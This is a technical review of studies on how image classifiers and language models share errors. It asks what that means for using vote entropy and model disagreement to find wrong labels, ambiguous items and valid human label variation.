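Like the 27 programmers, image classifiers share a specification, but they usually share their training data too, and often much of their design. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the random starting weights, or the order or sample of training images. The networks mostly erred on the same validation images, regardless of the change.

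The 13 networks had an average accuracy of 69%. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every image had been equally hard and the networks had erred independently, the number of correct networks per image would have followed a binomial distribution. All 13 would then have been right on only 0.8% of the images, and there would probably have been no image that all 13 got wrong.

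The pattern also held for 11 very different models, including one trained on pairs of images and text. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

Meding and colleagues attribute this to the images. When they removed the images on which nearly all the models agreed, the errors of many pairs of models overlapped about as much as expected by chance. But this test is biased towards their explanation, because removing unanimous cases automatically lowers agreement. With three models, every remaining image splits them two to one, so only one of the three pairs agrees on it. Average agreement is therefore one third, however similar the models are. The effect is weaker with 11 models but doesn't disappear.

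In a more convincing test, people saw one image that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong. People picked out the difficult one 81% of the time, so the difficulty is at least partly visible in the picture. Guo's later check of labels that all classifiers rejected also shows that some of the shared "errors" are correct answers to mislabelled images.

### The same wrong answers in language models

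Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they calculated how often both models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both missed.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
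| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same answer if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base design | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds up the published effects for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, accuracy matters much more than a shared developer. Two models from different companies may start making more similar errors just because both get better.

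The third dataset contained 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, which 20 models rated for fit. The models' differences from the human ratings were also highly correlated with each other, but here sharing a developer had no clear effect.

Models from different developers are sometimes very similar. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

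The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a good exam. Suppose each model that misses a question independently picks the three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two such models will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), even if they share no training data. A figure like Helm's 60% can therefore come largely from attractive wrong answers. Whatever causes models to agree on a wrong answer, checking for disagreement will not reveal the error.

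### When the majority loses to the best model

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three other models were also more accurate than the vote.

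The models' individual error rates alone don't explain this. Their average accuracy was 74.6%, and the majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't justify Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer even though voting can't recover it.

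The questions that nearly all the models missed will interest anyone checking a benchmark. Some referred to a document the models never received, one depended on contested legal doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

A panel's vote sometimes does better than each of its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Even there, the members' errors were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.36.

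### The effective number of forecasters

To put a number on lost independence, we can ask how many independent forecasters would be as useful as a correlated group. Suppose *M* forecasters make errors that average zero, all with the same variance *σ²*, and every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

(1/*M*²) [*Mσ²* + *M*(*M* − 1)*ρσ²*] = *σ²* [1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*] / *M*

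The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the individual forecasters and the second from the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs. If *K* forecasters were independent, the variance of their average error would be *σ²*/*K*. Setting the two equal gives

*K* = *M* / [1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*]

*K* falls from *M* when there is no correlation to 1 when correlation is perfect. For any positive correlation *ρ*, *K* cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many forecasters are in the group.

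Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742 for the three pairs, an average of 0.771. The three models are therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2, independent forecasters, and a thousand models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.3.

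The formula assumes that the group's answer is a plain average, that each model's errors vary by the same amount, and that errors are equally correlated between every pair of models. It also leaves out any bias that the whole group shares. Spiro's models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and combining their answers in a plain average would not remove that bias.

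A value near 1 also doesn't have to mean that the forecasts are bad. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they make the same error on every toss. Their correlation is 1 and their effective number is 1, yet nobody could do better. Some of the 0.771 comes from outcomes that were hard for anyone to foresee. But the Metaculus community's squared error was only about half that of the models, so some of the models' error was probably avoidable. (The community could follow the news while a question was open, which gave it an advantage.)

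The same formula gives similarly low numbers when applied to whether answers are right or wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6.

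### Why the number doesn't apply to vote entropy

The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, so Kohli's nine models need not have the same vote entropy as two independent ones. Vote entropy depends on how the answers to one question divide. The correlation between the models' right and wrong answers doesn't determine this division, because it doesn't reflect which wrong answer each model chose.

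The effective number of models doesn't determine how well vote entropy detects errors. Suppose three models answer questions with four options, and all three are right on 90% of the questions and wrong on the other 10%. The correlation between their errors is 1, so their effective number is 1. If they always choose the same wrong option, vote entropy is zero on every question and doesn't identify any errors. If they always choose three different wrong options, vote entropy is 1.58 bits on every question they miss and zero on the rest, so it identifies every error without a false alarm.

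Kohli's results fall between these extremes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. Nine independent models of similar accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Still, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time when the models disagreed, compared with 9.1% when all nine agreed. Disagreement therefore helped identify errors, even though the panel was worth only two votes by the formula.

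*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) shows that the effective size of a group of models depends on what its votes are used for. On similar language tasks, 32 models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 votes for deciding which answer was right, but 2.3 to 3.8 for estimating how answers were distributed. Neither range measures the effective size for vote entropy.

### Common difficulty or common bias?

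Errors can be correlated even if models answer each question independently. Suppose every model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a test and 55% of the time on the hard half. Across the whole test, the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.21, only because both fail more often on the hard half. This correlation comes from common difficulty, not from common bias, which would draw the models towards the same wrong answer.

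When models struggle with a question and guess differently, their votes split and entropy rises. If they share a bias that leads them to the same wrong answer, entropy stays low and does not reveal the error.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. When they allowed each combination of question and answer option to have its own difficulty, the remaining correlation between models was much smaller, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

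Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, so this result doesn't establish that difficulty explains the shared errors. A question looks hard if all the models share a bias on it. They demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, models built from many decision trees, which predicted people's incomes. The forests seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity became visible only when the comparison included other kinds of model. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors. For Helm, they could not tell whether the shared errors came from difficulty or from similarity between the models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models formed groups that matched their origins better than their strengths in different subjects, which suggests that some of the similarity there is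 real.

Kohli measured the difficulty of each sentence pair by how much 100 people disagreed about it. He simulated nine models that had the same error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when difficulty was divided into more levels. The results are compatible because every model can still get a question wrong that people find easy.

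Numerical estimates allow a more direct test of common bias because they can be too high or too low. If a question is merely hard, one model may guess far too high and another far too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models usually erred in the same direction, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. Possible mistakes in the answer key affected only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the shared error very little. This is the clearest evidence here for common bias, at least for small models and this kind of question.

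Spiro suggests that the bias may come from overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human preferences and similar model designs, but his study can't separate their effects.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Choosing models from different developers is a sensible start, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. For Kohli's nine models, these correlations differed by less than 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of models from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to miss the same items.

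Stronger models can still be the better choice because they make fewer errors, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two average models are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Their agreement hides errors on 6% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on only 3% and choose the same wrong answer in 74% of those cases, their agreement hides errors on 2.2% of all questions.

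The most reliable way to choose models is to test candidates on checked items like those under review and count how often each pair gives the same wrong answer. A pair that nearly always does so should count as one vote. Kohli's effective number settled after about 200 items, but his models were wrong on roughly a third of them. A model with a 5% error rate would make only about ten errors on 200 items, which is too few to judge how much its errors overlap with another model's.

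Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a method that needs no checked items. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. If two answers contain similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

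[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

For example, two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 50/120, or 0.42. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remaining distance reflects the order of the characters, not just which ones a model uses.

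Models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy, similarity of meaning and how attractive the wrong options were. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group more accurate or its disagreements more informative, so the measure is better suited to shortlisting models than to replacing a test on checked items.

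## Can model scores tell a wrong label from valid human disagreement?

Varied models make disagreement more informative, but a reviewer still has to decide what to do with a disputed label. When people label the same item differently, one may have made a mistake, or all may have good reasons, which researchers call human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) contrasts this variation with errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong label, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI-written answers, where people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

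### Three labels for one sentence pair

Many studies of label variation use natural language inference. In this task, people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the VariErr dataset to separate errors from valid variation in these labels. In one pair, the first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." According to the second, these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is."

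Between them, four annotators gave this pair all three labels and wrote a reason for each. One chose entailment because savouring something implies delight. Two chose neutral, and one of them explained that the students might be delighted or tortured by what they see. The fourth chose contradiction, reasoning that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy.

At least a month later, the annotators reread all the reasons. The annotator who had chosen entailment stood by their reason, as did one of the two who had chosen neutral, but the one who had chosen contradiction rejected theirs. VariErr therefore treats entailment and neutral as valid and contradiction as an error. The labels alone don't show which one is the error, because entailment and contradiction had one vote each. Keeping only the most common label, neutral, would have removed both the error and a valid label.

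Vote entropy is a single score for the whole pair, so a reviewer could use a high value as a reason to reread the pair, but not to identify "contradiction" as the label to delete.

### How VariErr defines an error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their 500 pairs at random from part of ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 crowd workers labelled every item. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They could give a pair several labels, with a one-sentence reason for each, or answer "I don't know". They wrote 1,933 reasons in total. In the second round, every annotator judged every reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it. Each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and about 15 on the second.

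A label is valid if at least one of the annotators who gave it still endorses at least one of their reasons for it. Otherwise, it is an error. The annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, an average of 1.76 per pair, and 129 of these labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing the errors left an average of 1.50 labels per pair, which means that much of the disagreement remained.

The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 pairs (37.6%). But 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs, so the higher figure presumably includes pairs in which an author rejected one reason but not the label.

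The definition relies on annotators to reject their own mistakes. An annotator who makes the same mistake twice keeps a wrong label in the valid set, and one who loses confidence in a good reason can cause a valid label to be counted as an error. In one pair, the first sentence gives a possible price of "5 or 6 cents" for newspaper inserts, and the second puts it as high as $5. The annotator who had chosen contradiction because of this difference later rejected that reason, although two of the other three accepted it. If the majority of the other annotators had decided each case, 236 labels would have counted as errors instead of 129.

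### Ranking the labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used each scoring method to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. They evaluated the rankings by average precision. At each true error in the list, they calculated the share of labels up to and including that one that were errors, then averaged those shares. For example, if the only errors are in first and fourth place, the shares are 100% and 50%, so the average precision is 75%. A random order scores about 14.7%, the overall error rate.

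The last column below shows the results of their ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them, fewest first, and breaking ties with each method.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision when breaking ties in label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 | 37.6 |
| Metadata Archaeology (training-based) | 17.7 | 18.3 | 44.2 |
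| Datamaps, variation in probability (training-based) | 22.3 | 22.7 | 50.0 |
| Datamaps, mean probability (training-based) | 22.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 | 47.4 |
| Label counts from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 | 49.8 |
| Label counts from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 | |
| Judgments by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 | 47.8 |

To compute the training-based scores, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained a small language model on the annotators' labels and recorded the probability it gave each label after every pass through the data. One version of Datamaps flags a label as suspicious if its mean probability is low. Metadata Archaeology compares a label's probabilities over time with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. It did worst of the three, even though half the dataset was already marked right or wrong for it.

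GPT-4 had more information because it read the annotators' reasons and rated how well each supported its label. GPT-3.5 also had the reasons but barely beat chance, so access to them was not enough by itself.

GPT-4 was good at finding disputed pairs, but it often mistook a valid label on those pairs for an error. Of its 100 most suspicious labels, 46 were errors and at most 11 were the only valid label for their pair, so at least 43 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label. The training-based scores had another weakness, because between 18 and 30 of their top 100 were the only valid label for the pair.

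Counting how many of the four annotators chose a label beat every automatic method. The definition of an error somewhat favors this score, because a label chosen by all four annotators counts as an error only if all four reject the reasons they gave for it. The count has only four possible values, so many labels tie. Breaking the ties by mean probability raised average precision from 40.8 to 50.4, higher than using the other annotators' judgments. This combination probably works because the training-based scores had little correlation with the human scores.

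The training-based scores track the probability one model assigns to a given label during training. Vote entropy is calculated from the predictions of separate models, without using the given label, so these results don't test it. No published study appears to have tested vote entropy on VariErr.

### Later work on VariErr

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used four newer open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote reasons for the possible labels and then rated how well they supported those labels. For the rating, it was given one reason at a time, all its own reasons, or the reasons from all four models. The best of the twelve combinations of model and setting was Llama-3.3-70B with all four models' reasons, which scored 26.8. This is higher than the training-based scores but lower than GPT-4's 31.3, although GPT-4 had the advantage of rating reasons written by people.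 The other eleven combinations scored between 13.6 and 22.6, and four of them did worse than chance.

A model's ability to write a reason for a label was poor evidence that the label was valid, because three of the models produced reasons for all three labels on nearly every pair. Reading the other models' reasons helped the larger models, raising Llama-70B from 22.6 to 26.8 and Qwen-72B from 16.7 to 18.8. But the score was still one model's rating and did not measure how much the four models disagreed.

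Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the VariErr labels and tested how well they predicted the votes of 100 crowd workers on other ChaosNLI pairs. Removing the labels that their own annotators had rejected made the predictions worse, raising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. One possible reason is that some crowd workers choose such labels too. If so, the ChaosNLI votes include mistakes as well as valid readings, and a model that matched their distribution perfectly would reproduce both.

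*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded label as the true label plus three kinds of error. One comes from a difficult or ambiguous item, one from an annotator's lasting tendencies or lack of expertise, and one from passing circumstances such as fatigue. The paper found evidence of all three in VariErr, but a label-free score can detect only the first.

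### Do models divide where people do?

If entropy across models detects human label variation, models should disagree on the same items as people. For images, the match is weak. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks gave a rank correlation of 0.315 with human votes on CIFAR-10H. Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often the networks and the people were each unanimous, both on CIFAR-10H and on FER+. FER+ contains small grey photographs of faces, and up to ten people voted for one of eight emotions on each. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

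| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which people divide | 64% | 72% |
| Images on which the eight models divide | 17% | 44% |
| Share of the models' divided images on which people also divide | 84% | 88% |
| Share of people's divided images on which the models also divide | 22% | 54% |

When the models disagree on an image, people usually do too, but people disagree on most of these images anyway. Agreement among the models is much less informative. On CIFAR-10H, all eight networks gave the same answer for 78% of the images that people disagreed on.

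This comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because each CIFAR-10H image has about 50 human votes but only eight model votes. Suppose each of 51 people clicks the wrong class 1% of the time on a clear image. All 51 will agree only 60% of the time, so 40% of clear images will look disputed. Eight models with the same error rate, if independent, would agree 92% of the time. Not all the human disagreement comes from careless clicking, since the minority votes tend to go to related classes, such as cat and dog. Still, correlations that account for the size of the split are a better guide than counts of unanimous images.

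Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, calculated such correlations on three image datasets. A deep ensemble did no better than one network with Monte Carlo dropout. On one of the datasets, CIFAR-N, every method had a correlation close to zero. Training a network on the distribution of human votes instead of a single label helped more, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H, which consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise.

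*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using the spread of labels in ReaL to measure human disagreement. For almost all the methods, old and new, the rank correlation with that spread was between 0.37 and 0.46. Some of this correlation may come from how ReaL was built, because it used models to choose which images people reviewed. If the unreviewed images counted as unanimous, the models' output partly determined which images looked undisputed.

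| Dataset | Model score | Correlation with human entropy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Vote entropy of eight networks | 0.32 (rank) | Singh and Pakrashi |
| CIFAR-10H | Entropy of a deep ensemble | 0.21 (linear) | Mendes and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10H | Entropy of one network with dropout | 0.22 (linear) | Mendes and colleagues |
| ImageNet-16H | Entropy of a deep ensemble | 0.35 (linear) | Mendes and colleagues |
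| ImageNet-16H | Entropy of one network with dropout | 0.34 (linear) | Mendes and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Best score from almost any of 18 methods | 0.37–0.46 (rank) | Mucsányi and colleagues |

A reviewer can't reliably separate ambiguous cases from hard ones by splitting the entropy of the average into average entropy and the disagreement term. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts rose and fell together on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split.

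### Ensembles and votes on ChaosNLI

ChaosNLI contains 4,645 language items. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers selected items on which the original annotators had disagreed or a model's prediction had differed from the majority label. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports that with 100 new votes per item, the most common label changed for 22% of the items. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If 55% of people favour entailment and 45% favour neutral, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will choose neutral 41% of the time.

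Models miss the majority label more often on disputed items. In the original study, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), most models were right on at most 60% of the items in the group with the least human agreement. This supports using mismatches between model predictions and the majority label to find disputed items, but it doesn't show that the models' entropy would find them.

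Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, measured the distance between an ensemble's average prediction and the distribution of the 100 human votes. No published study appears to give a correlation between ensemble entropy and human entropy on ChaosNLI. On the items that VariErr also draws from, the ensemble's average distance was 0.293, compared with 0.302 for a single model, 0.302 for a chance baseline and an estimated 0.070 for people. On another part of the collection, the ensemble did much better than chance (0.209 against 0.383) but only slightly better than one model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they were all adapted from the same pretrained language model.

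Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 items with full vote counts to find a single number for flattening all of one model's predictions, which cut the model's distance from 0.302 to 0.202. However, this method adjusts every item in the same way, so it may do little to improve the order in which a reviewer would see the items.

Results for other language tasks vary. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the entropy of single models' predictions with the entropy of human emotion labels. The rank correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose language models and 0.47 for a smaller model trained on the task. For textual and visual entailment, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also found generally small correlations between human uncertainty and the number of labels a model treated as plausible.

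The most encouraging results come from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models classify 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers independently classified the same texts using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with each other substantially more on texts the researchers also disagreed about. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models, which is good evidence that the vagueness had caused some of the disagreement.

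### Why the two kinds of disagreement differ

Models can all give the same top answer for an ambiguous item even if they have learned exactly how people disagree about it. Suppose 60% of people label a blurred picture "cat" and 40% label it "dog". The entropy of the human votes is 0.97 bits. A perfect model would give "cat" a probability of 0.6, so every perfect model would choose "cat" as its top answer, and the entropy of the models' votes would be zero. The entropy of their averaged probabilities would be 0.97 bits, but only if those probabilities were accurate.

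Zhou and colleagues give a milder example from ChaosNLI. The first sentence describes a professor who began her career as a clerk to a federal judge, and the second states that her career benefited from the clerkship. A third of the crowd workers chose entailment and two thirds chose neutral. A model run repeatedly with dropout gave entailment 16% and neutral 84%. It ranked the two answers in the same order as the workers did but understated the share who chose entailment.

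People may also disagree because of what they know or value. A doctor and a layperson may label a health claim differently, while several models trained on similar text may all give it the same label. Models can also disagree where people agree if the item is a hard case, such as an object seen from an unusual angle. Singh and Pakrashi's models disagreed on 19% of the faces that had a unanimous human vote. These images take a reviewer some time to check but do not need a second label.

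Training also affects which items look ambiguous to a model, as it did with the generated ambiguous images. Shared instructions may matter too, and could explain why the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that the researchers disagreed on.

### Using disagreement to revise the instructions

If unclear instructions cause much of the disagreement, correcting individual labels won't stop it from recurring. He and colleagues used vote entropy among six language models to decide where experts should clarify the codebook, the document that defines each label. Two experts had spent six months revising this codebook, meeting weekly to discuss cases on which they disagreed. He and colleagues had the models apply its earliest version to 6,595 tutors' remarks that the experts had never seen. They then compared three ways for experts to help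 a language model revise the codebook, all based on the remarks with high normalised vote entropy.

In the first, the language model proposed changes, and experts accepted, rejected or edited them. The model had no guidance on which side of a disputed boundary the experts considered correct. In the second, the model used recurring disagreements to write six questions for each label under review, and the experts answered them without seeing the remarks. In the third, the experts labelled the disputed remarks themselves and explained their choices, and the model used these explanations to write new rules.

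To test a codebook, He and colleagues had several language models apply it to the same set of remarks, then compared their combined answer with the label the experts had agreed on. The codebook the experts had revised over six months gave 57.8% accuracy. The one based on experts' labels and explanations reached 64.9%, and the best version based on questions reached 60.5%. Both took only a few more hours of expert work. Two existing methods that improve instructions automatically, without expert labels, made the earliest codebook worse.

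The gain shows that a few expert explanations can be very useful to a language model, but it doesn't show how much vote entropy contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison in which the experts explained the same number of randomly chosen remarks. The comparison may also favour the new codebooks because a language model wrote them for language models to follow, whereas the experts could rely on rules they had discussed but never written down. Even with the best codebook, about a third of the answers differed from the experts' labels.

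He and colleagues also calculated a disagreement score for each label, to help decide which definitions to review. It is the average normalised vote entropy of the remarks that received the label, weighted by how many models chose it for each remark. They warn that this score doesn't measure whether the label, or any model's prediction, is wrong. Suppose all six models label one remark "praise" but split three to three between "praise" and "encouragement" on another. The normalised entropies are 0 and 0.39. "Praise" has six votes from the first remark and three from the second, so its score is 0.13. All three votes for "encouragement" come from the second remark, so its score is 0.39. Reviewers would check the definition of "encouragement" first, even if it is the correct label for that remark and the three votes for "praise" are the mistakes.

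## Does disagreement still predict errors when a question has several right answers?

Suppose two language models answer the question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" One always answers mafic rock, a dark, iron-rich group that includes basalt, and the other always answers granite. Both are right, because mafic rocks dominate the crust under the oceans and granite dominates the continents (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*).

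Now suppose the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and one model always answers insulin while the other always answers cortisol. This time one of them is wrong, but vote entropy and the disagreement term are both still 1 bit, as they were for the previous question. Nobody could tell from these scores whether the models disagree because the question is ambiguous or because one of them doesn't know the answer.

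### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out when the spread of answers must reflect a lack of knowledge. They assume that every question has a true distribution of answers, *p\**. For the insulin question, *p\** puts all the probability on insulin. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of *p\**, and epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p\** to the model's prediction *p*. It measures how far a prediction is from the truth, not how far models are from each other.

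If only one answer is right, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty equals −log₂ *p*(right answer). High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the prediction's entropy is at least 0.88 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.7. Whichever is right, the epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits.

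Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is. A prediction with an entropy of 0.47 bits or less gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 3.32 bits. If the model's average loss over all questions is 0.5 bits, these confident errors can make up at most 15% of all questions (0.5/3.32). If 80% of the predictions are this confident, at most 19% of those are wrong, and the confident predictions that are right have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.15 bits or less.

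Both results carry over to groups of models. The disagreement term can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because the models' average entropy is never negative. Strong disagreement therefore means the averaged prediction has high entropy, and when a question has one right answer, a high-entropy prediction is far from the truth. For weak disagreement, we also have to assume that the models are accurate on average. This assumption limits how often they can all be certain of the same wrong answer, but we can't use it to identify the questions where that happens.

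### What a second right answer changes

These guarantees require the true distribution to put all its probability on one answer. Suppose the models' averaged prediction for the rock question is half mafic and half granite. Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also even, but 1 bit if granite is the only right answer. The prediction's entropy is 1 bit in both cases, and any other score calculated from this prediction alone would also be the same. Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem exists for every prediction. The true distribution might match the prediction exactly, or it might put all its probability on the prediction's least likely answer, in which case epistemic uncertainty is at least log₂ *K* bits for *K* possible answers.

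The disagreement term has the same problem. When the true distribution is split evenly between two answers and each of two models is certain of a different one, the term reaches 1 bit, its maximum for two models, even though the average of their predictions matches the true distribution exactly. The high value does reflect a fault in the individual models, since each is far from the truth by itself, but it is a false alarm for someone deciding whether to trust their combined prediction.

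To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated *p\** by counting how often each valid answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. They used another model to check that the passages state the fact. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of about 1.6 bits. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a collection of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, which is based on real search queries. They call the results MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

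The next table shows how well two scores rank questions by epistemic uncertainty. The figures are concordance values, which work like AUROC for a continuous quantity, so 0.5 is chance. The ensemble consists of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, and the ranges cover versions with and without instruction training.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
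| Semantic entropy of one model | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |

On MAQA\*, disagreement between three models from different developers was no better than chance at predicting errors. Better models don't solve this and may make it worse. As Gemma models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model's answers vary mostly because it is unsure of any answer, but a large model may give different answers because it knows several correct ones.

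The weak point is the estimate of *p\**. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses the Wikipedia counts, which have the advantage of not depending on any model's predictions. But it isn't obvious that a good model should name heat, fuel and oxygen as often as Wikipedia does. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, yet its epistemic uncertainty by this measure is about 3 bits because it never gives the other two answers. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement doesn't track distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, but it doesn't show how well disagreement finds wrong answers.

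### Finding wrong answers

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions, with help from GPT-5 and human checkers. The first version has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, so the only acceptable response is to ask for clarification. Using versions of the same question avoids comparing datasets that differ in other ways.

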